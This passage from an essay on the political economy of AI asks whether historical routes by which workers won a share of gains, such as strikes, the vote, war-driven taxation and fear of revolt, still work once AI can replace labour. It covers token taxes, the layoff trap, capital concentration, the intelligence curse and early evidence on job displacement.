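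The evidence from Norway is more direct. Its parliament rejected the eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915 but passed it in 1919, after radicals had taken over the Labour Party and joined the Comintern. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, quote a Conservative prime minister who in 1920 thought people were expecting "the hardest of civil wars". A Conservative minister called the pensions law of 1923 "policy aimed at the preservation of society". Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War, so these reforms were not a reward for fighting.

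The fear of revolt faded in 1923–24. Reforms already in force survived, but politicians never enacted the ones they had only promised. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that the rich abandon promises once they feel safe. Norway had also widened the vote in 1919 and adopted an electoral system that gave socialists a fairer share of seats, which probably helped workers defend the laws they had won. Rasmussen and Knutsen add that new communist parties kept the threat alive in many countries. Countries that had received invitations still had shorter legal working hours at the end of the Cold War.

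### Reasons to share without a revolt

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many in the British elite wanted a wider franchise for their own benefit. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to spend. With 100 voters, he can buy each one with a £10 favour. With 10,000 voters, each favour is worth only 10 pence, so he does better by building a water supply worth £1 to each voter. Rich people who received no favours could therefore prefer the wider franchise. Growing towns badly needed sewers and clean water, and local spending on public health rose after the reforms. The argument helps to explain the 1832 Reform Act, but not why Norwegian politicians hurried to accept reforms they had rejected four years earlier.

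Employers also had reasons to support schooling. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in 2006 that as machines became more complex, factory owners needed workers who could read and calculate, and so were willing to pay taxes for schools. They found that members of Parliament from areas whose industries used more skilled workers were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling. One vote is limited evidence, and fear of the new voters played a part too. Robert Lowe, who had opposed the 1867 reform, said after it passed that Parliament would have to teach "our future masters" their letters.

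Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage attribute high taxes on the rich mainly to mass warfare. Using up to two centuries of tax rates from about twenty countries, they found that governments raised top rates sharply when they conscripted large armies. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Extending the vote made little difference by itself. They argue that people accepted a "conscription of wealth" as fair because the state was forcing poor men to risk their lives while some businesses profited from the war. Governments also needed the money, but they had paid for many earlier wars by borrowing and by taxing ordinary goods.

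Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only four things have greatly reduced inequality: mass warfare, violent revolution, the collapse of states and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from about 20% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945. The pattern is strong for very large falls in inequality, but catastrophes often reduce it by destroying wealth without making the poor richer. Peaceful changes, such as the growth of American unions, have also had measurable effects, though the unions too gained many of their members during a war.

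### Which motives depend on needing people

These accounts differ in what the people at the top stood to lose.

| Account | Why the elite shared | What it needed from ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Robinson | To avoid a revolution | That they did not revolt |
| Party rivalry | To win elections | Votes, once they had them |
| Lizzeri and Persico | To get public services instead of patronage | Little |
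| Galor and Moav | To get educated workers | Skilled work |
| Scheve and Stasavage | To repay a sacrifice in war | Military service |
| Scheidel | Usually did not choose to | Work after a plague, military service in a mass war |

An employer who no longer needs skilled workers loses the reason to pay for schools that Galor and Moav describe, and a government that fights with a small professional army has less reason to compensate conscripts. Scheve and Stasavage expect that modern weapons have already weakened the motive to compensate conscripts. Fear of revolt and competition for votes do not depend directly on people having jobs, but a revolt is more frightening if the rebels can stop production or if the soldiers sent against them might refuse to fire. Several motives usually operated at once. British soldiers who came home in 1918, for example, were voters, union members and trained fighters.

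### Taxing AI

Most current proposals for sharing the gains from AI ask voters and legislators to use taxes. Governments have a further reason to consider them, because they raise much of their money from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise by taxing labour:

**highest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)**

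Here ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from 40% of GDP when labour's share is 50% to about 18% when labour's share is 20%. A government that relied on taxing wages could therefore run short of money just as more people needed help.

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that tax breaks help to pay for the AI boom, which gives little back to the public purse. He groups most of the options by who would pay:

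| Group | Examples | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Taxes on electricity, water or property | Operators, owners and cloud providers |
| Chips | Tariffs or export fees | Data centre operators, importers and exporters |
| Data | Taxes on collecting or selling personal data | AI developers, platforms and data brokers |
| AI companies and products | Taxes on tokens, revenue or windfall profits | AI companies and business users |
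| Automation | Robot taxes, or equal tax rates on labour and capital | Employers |

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process, and AI companies usually bill for them. Under the proposal from Irwin and colleagues, a customer's government would add a percentage to the bill and keep the money, which would help countries that have no AI companies.

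The company that rents out the computers would check the number of tokens. If it could not, officials would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. The first two methods do not yet work reliably, because AI companies can hide or miscount tokens. The same sentence also takes more tokens in some languages than others. A business that runs a free model on its own computers buys no tokens, so the authors suggest that governments keep a register of advanced chips.

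The proposal also exempts businesses that buy AI to make something else, so that the tax does not discourage investment. An employer that replaced its office staff with AI would usually be exempt, while a person using a chatbot at home would pay the token tax. The tax could replace some lost revenue, but it would do little to discourage employers from automating, which undermines one of the main arguments for it. Extending it to businesses would fix that, but it would also tax AI that helps workers do their jobs.

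The authors answer several other objections:

- **It would slow innovation or drive companies abroad.** They would exempt small companies and start the tax only when AI profits are very large. Taxing customers where they live also gives an AI company less reason to move.
- **Cheap AI would spread its benefits further than a tax could.** They reply that preventing unemployment and lower living standards matters more than low prices. But AI companies may pass the tax on, so part of the burden would fall on the people it is meant to help.
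- **Taxing computation would be simpler.** Governments could charge for each calculation a chip performs, which is easier to measure. But if engineers halved the calculations needed for the same piece of work, the tax on it would halve too.
- **The United States could block it.** They suggest that countries act together. The danger is real, since Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

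Representative Casar announced a bill to tax AI tokens in August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). If AI caused mass unemployment, the bill would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren is a leading advocate of taxing the industry, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), which also mentions a proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the leading AI companies to give half their shares to a public fund that would pay dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

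Congress has passed none of these bills, and no country is known to tax tokens. The nearest existing laws are narrower. Since 2020, Britain has taxed large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces at 2% of their British revenue. The 2017 South Korean law that newspapers called the first robot tax only reduced existing tax relief for companies that invest in automation.

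## Whether these methods still work when employers need fewer workers

A tax on AI needs only voters and a government willing to collect it, but most of the other methods worked because somebody needed the people making the demand. General Motors could not build cars without its workers, and the Union army wanted the labour of people who had escaped slavery. The strongest argument against relying on this history is that advanced AI would remove that need, first for employers and then for governments.

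### When a strike wins nothing

In the earlier example, AI raised a worker's output to $200 a day and the employer's fallback to $130, which left a surplus of only $10. If the AI improves until the employer can earn $140 without the worker, whose outside option is $60, nothing is left to divide:

**200 − 140 − 60 = 0**

The worker then earns $60, no more than they would have without the job. A higher bargaining weight does not raise the wage, because there is no surplus to share. A strike does not raise it either, because the employer still earns $140 while the staff are out. Strikers could reduce those earnings only by stopping the AI, for example if the people who supply its electricity joined them.

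Income from outside the job still helps workers, but benefits paid only to people without work can end jobs. Suppose the government raises those benefits from $60 to $80 a day. The worker would be $20 better off, but the employer would now have to pay at least $80 to someone who adds only $60, so the job would disappear. A dividend for everyone avoids this. If the government took a quarter of the employer's $140 and shared it out, the worker would get $35 with or without the job, and the employer would have no new reason to end it.

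### Wages when AI can do every job

An AI that does the whole job and leaves the employer $140 out of $200 must cost $60 a day to run, and no employer would pay a person more than that. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this limit to the whole economy. In his model AI can do every kind of work, but each job uses up some compute (computing power). Compute always has other valuable uses, so it never becomes free and wages do not fall to zero:

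**highest wage = compute needed to copy the worker × value of a unit of compute**

Restrepo separates essential work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from work that need not expand, such as hospitality or the arts. In his account, AI ends up doing all the essential kinds of work, sometimes alongside people. It may leave some of the rest to people, because doing that work with AI would use compute that is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo presents this only as a possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported it as a claim that AI will not automate most human work. Those jobs would be secure, but their pay would not keep growing, since a large enough rise would make it worth switching to AI.

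Labour's share of income then shrinks as the stock of computers grows. It can be no larger than:

**compute needed to copy all workers ÷ (that compute + all machine compute)**

Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At those rates, the world's computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match eight billion brains, at which point this ceiling would fall to 50%. The compute used for frontier AI doubles every six months, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). If all computing grew that fast, this would take roughly 8 to 11 years. The estimate is very rough, because total computing grows more slowly and because AI may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

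Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before advanced AI. If a cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn at least their old wages. If markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must be adding at least as much where they are now.

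The argument is sound if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. But the people in the zone would also need farmland and energy, and AI companies might outbid them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both, which reduces this danger but does not remove it. His result concerns total wages, so workers in a single trade can still be ruined, as the handloom weavers were. Wages adjust gradually if compute is the main constraint, but if compute is plentiful and automation depends on better software, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that only people could do.

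### Why competing firms automate too much

Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces them loses some of its own sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that this is not enough to hold back competing firms, because most of the sales lost through a company's layoffs would have gone to other firms.

Suppose seven firms sell similar products. AI does a job for $30 that costs $100 in wages, so replacing a worker saves $70. The worker recovers $30 through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 in sales, but the firm that cut the job loses only a seventh of that, or $5. Each further task is harder to automate, which stops firms short of replacing everyone. With the difficulty Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas choose for their illustration, the share of work that firms automate is:

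**each firm deciding alone: 0.70 − 0.05 = 65%**

**all firms deciding together: 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%**

Owners and workers would both be better off at 35%, but a firm that held back alone would lose the savings and still suffer from its rivals' cuts. The mill owners who could not shorten the working day on their own had the same problem. Most of the usual remedies do not solve it:

| Remedy | Share of work that firms automate |
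|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Basic income for everyone | 65% |
| Tax on profits | 65% |
| Workers receive 10% of profits | 65% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% |
| Tax of $30 on each automated job | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales however many jobs it cuts, and a tax on profits always takes the same fraction, so neither changes how many jobs the firm chooses to cut. Severance pay and retraining reduce excessive job cuts, but prevent them only if they replace everything the displaced workers would have spent. A tax on automation works because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it cuts jobs.

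This is a good reason to doubt that firms will restrain themselves, but the numbers are only illustrative. Nobody spends half their income on one industry's products, so the seven firms have to stand for most of the economy. The basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits there therefore matters a great deal. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits there, the gap narrows. They also count income in money, which leaves out part of what buyers gain from cheaper goods. A basic income would not save jobs, but it would still support people who had lost them.

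### Who would own the machines

If wages become a small part of national income, what people receive depends mostly on what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as capital accumulated, the return on each unit of it fell and wages rose. In Allen's model of the Industrial Revolution, Engels' pause ended in a similar way.

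Robots that can use the hammers would end this correction. Trammell and Patel measure current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which rises towards 1 as inequality grows. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, which 42% of Americans don't own. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest they give on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Income inequality would probably rise further, because a modest family house would gain little from automation and company shares would gain a lot.

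Trammell and Patel therefore want a steeply progressive tax on capital, but automation would make capital easier to move. Factories now have to be near suitable workers, whereas robot factories could go almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts reinvesting all the returns in the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much as the other after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, but after a year if it is 100%. Land and other natural resources cannot move, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

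Sharing out the gains would be harder still in countries without AI companies, because the profits would go to foreign owners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that officials cannot easily separate the extra profit on AI from an ordinary return. They would have to tax something visible, such as the licence fee a local business pays to use AI. A tax on robots as equipment would miss the profit on the software that runs them.

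### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that governments would keep sharing this income. They compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil does not depend on taxing a skilled population, so it has less reason to build schools or listen to complaints. Researchers call this pattern the resource curse. Siegle (2019), in *Governance strategies to remedy the natural resource curse*, writes that resource-rich countries typically grow more slowly and suffer more corruption and oppression than others at similar incomes.

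Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil fields still need some workers and eventually run dry. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a rise in the corporate tax share towards those oil shares as a sign that the resource curse had begun. They also expect competition between countries to discourage redistribution, since a government that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

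*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond governments. People influence society deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and armies cannot function without them. AI that replaced them would end the second kind of influence. It would also weaken votes and purchases, because people without wages spend less and AI companies could use their wealth to shape laws and opinion. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. People might live well for a long time while losing their say over the economy's direction.

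One of the co-authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects people without jobs to have little left but activism. If 30% or 40% of the population had time to protest every day, he thinks governments would restrict civil liberties, and they would no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. He admits he has no conclusive argument against people keeping some small share of the income. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public schooling, though he presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

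### Votes, courts and spending

History only partly supports the claim that governments treat people well because they need them. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and pensions are among the largest items in rich countries' budgets. Being needed did not guarantee good treatment either. Planters depended on enslaved workers, and many eastern European lords responded to labour shortages by imposing serfdom. When people's work is valuable, the powerful have a reason to control them as well as to reward them.

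*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Their financial reason to use that power would grow. In the earlier example, where the average income was £100, someone on £50 gained £20 from a 40% tax shared out equally. If automation cut that person's income to £10 and the average stayed the same, they would gain £36. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They still expect a tax on capital to slow growth more than it does today. Displaced workers could also keep spending if the tax replaced their pay, so companies would still have a reason to serve them.

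The reply depends on those in power continuing to obey elections and courts. They may not, as the history of the South after Reconstruction shows, when most Black Southerners lost the vote. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti thinks democracy could survive without needing its voters, but only out of habit, which he calls fragile. This is the weakest point in the optimistic case, though it is a danger rather than a trend anyone has yet measured.

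### What the oil states show

Oil money has had very different results across countries. Drago and Laine themselves cite Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues, who also compare AI income with oil income, wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

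Norway did best of all, saving more than $1.7 trillion of its oil income, or over $300,000 for each resident. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but they think few countries could copy Norway. That is less discouraging for AI than it sounds, because many of the countries where AI could replace workers first are already democracies, whereas many oil states were not.

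Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that it did not. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it did after about 1980, once governments had taken control of the oil from foreign companies. If they are right, who collects the income from AI matters, as well as how much there is.

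Oman's rulers shared the oil money partly because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine do not expect fear of revolt to have this effect on a state with advanced AI, because the state could use AI to detect opponents early and drones to defeat them. Trammell and Patel answer that people who are not needed for production can still have power if many of them could cause great damage, for example with an engineered virus. They hope for some less terrible way to spread power, but do not describe one.

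### Work that AI still needs from people

Some jobs may last because customers want a person to do them. The economist Alex Imas, whom Borretti quotes, expects work to move into care, teaching, hospitality and live performance. This could prevent mass unemployment without restoring workers' leverage. Borretti points out that a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not force anyone to give in. In France about four fifths of the economy is services, but he thinks the rest, such as transport, still lets strikers stop the country. Drago and Laine add that parents may want human teachers for their children, but someone has to pay for the schools.

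AI also depends on the people who build data centres, make chips and supply electricity, and on towns that allow data centres to be built. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers over office workers. Electricians and chip workers already have this kind of leverage, as the Samsung bonuses showed. But they are seldom the workers AI threatens first, and their leverage will shrink as robots improve.

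### Changing what the technology does

Companies and governments can also choose which kinds of AI to develop. Drago and Laine give the example of the ancient world, where bronze was scarce enough for a small warrior elite to monopolise weapons. Iron was cheap enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine do not expect better institutions alone to be stable, so they want developers to build AI that keeps people economically useful.

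Acemoglu and Johnson also want AI that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential for ever is hopeless, because the gains from automating everything would be too large. Both could be right, since steering AI towards helping workers could preserve their leverage for some years, even if not for ever. A tax on automation would encourage this without officials having to pick the right inventions.

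### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress so far has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

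The bargaining formula gives a rough estimate of how this could affect pay. Suppose a project is worth $200, the freelancer's outside option is $60, a failed project is worth nothing, and running and checking the AI cost nothing. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, the client's fallback is $5 and the freelancer gets about $128. At 41.3%, the fallback is about $83 and the freelancer gets about $89. At 70%, the fallback is $140 and there is no surplus left to share. Checking does cost money, so the real effect is smaller. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely.

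Companies have begun to attribute large job cuts to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who cite this case, also report that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because investors may prefer that explanation to hearing that a company hired too many people. Employers filing layoff notices in New York at first reported no cuts caused by automation.

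Studies of employment show smaller effects, concentrated among the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no effect larger than 1% on earnings or hours. Both studies cover years before the strongest AI agents existed, so they probably understate the effects possible now.

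Call centres offer one of the clearest signs that workers are being replaced. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Employment fell as chatbots spread, but this does not prove that chatbots caused the fall. The Philippine industry still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

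On this evidence, employers could replace many more workers than they have replaced so far. The threat of replacement can lower pay before anyone loses a job, so workers' bargaining position may already be worse than it appears from employment figures.

### How long the earlier reforms took

| Reform | Starting point | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of slavery in most British colonies | Campaign begins, 1787 | Abolition Act, 1833 | 46 |
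| Ten-hour day in British textile mills | Oastler's letter, 1830 | Ten Hours Act, 1847 | 17 |
| Lawful strikes and picketing in Britain | Combination Act, 1799 | Reforms of 1875 | 76 |
| Votes for all British men | People's Charter, 1838 | Reform of 1918 | 80 |
| Lasting US federal limits on child labour | First federal law, 1916 | Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 22 |

By comparison, the real earnings of handloom weavers fell by more than half in the 14 years after 1806. Most of these reforms came too late to help the people whose losses had prompted them.

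AI is improving much faster than looms did. The testing organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Lawmaking is slower, and California's law on automated dismissals will take effect 21 months after the governor vetoed an earlier version. In the first 13 of those months, the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold.

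Two things make the comparison less bleak. Businesses take time to reorganise around new technology, so jobs are changing much more slowly than AI test scores. Reform has also come quickly when people already had leverage. Norway passed an eight-hour day in 1919 after rejecting it in 1915, and the strikers at Flint won recognition in six weeks. The long delays came mostly from the time it took people to organise or win the vote, and many workers threatened by AI can already vote.

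### Which conditions survive

The earlier methods depend on employers' need for workers to different degrees, so automation would not weaken them all equally.

| Method | If AI does part of the work | If AI does nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising demand for labour | Raises pay where AI makes people's work more valuable, as spinning machines did for weavers | Pay cannot exceed the cost of having AI do the same work |
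| Breaking or blocking machines | Opponents can delay data centres and bargain over them | Owners can build elsewhere, and the state can guard the sites with AI |
| Campaigns like abolition | Voters can help people who have no leverage of their own | Allies can still help, but no rival employer or army wants the victims' labour |
| Protective laws | Limits on hours and dismissals still protect people in jobs | Only laws that reserve work for people help, and buyers or taxpayers bear the cost |
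| Strikes | Work where AI cannot cover for the strikers | Work only for the few who keep the AI running |
| Bargains over machinery | Workers can sell their consent while the employer needs it | Employers no longer need consent, so only existing promises have value |
| Profit and ownership claims | Workers with leverage can win new claims | Existing claims grow with profits, but strikes cannot win new ones |
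| The vote | Majorities can tax the gains and pay for benefits | Majorities have more to gain, provided that governments obey elections |

The order in which people use these methods therefore matters. Workers who can still stop production could use that power to win shares or a public fund, which would keep paying out after strikes became ineffective. Similarly, Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

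Later governments can weaken an early law, however, as the cuts to Alaska's oil dividend showed. Trammell and Patel prefer to spread ownership of capital, because a tax on income or spending leaves control of the machines with the same few people. Widely held shares would also be harder to take away than a yearly payment, since a government can cut a payment in its budget but would have to seize shares from millions of voters.
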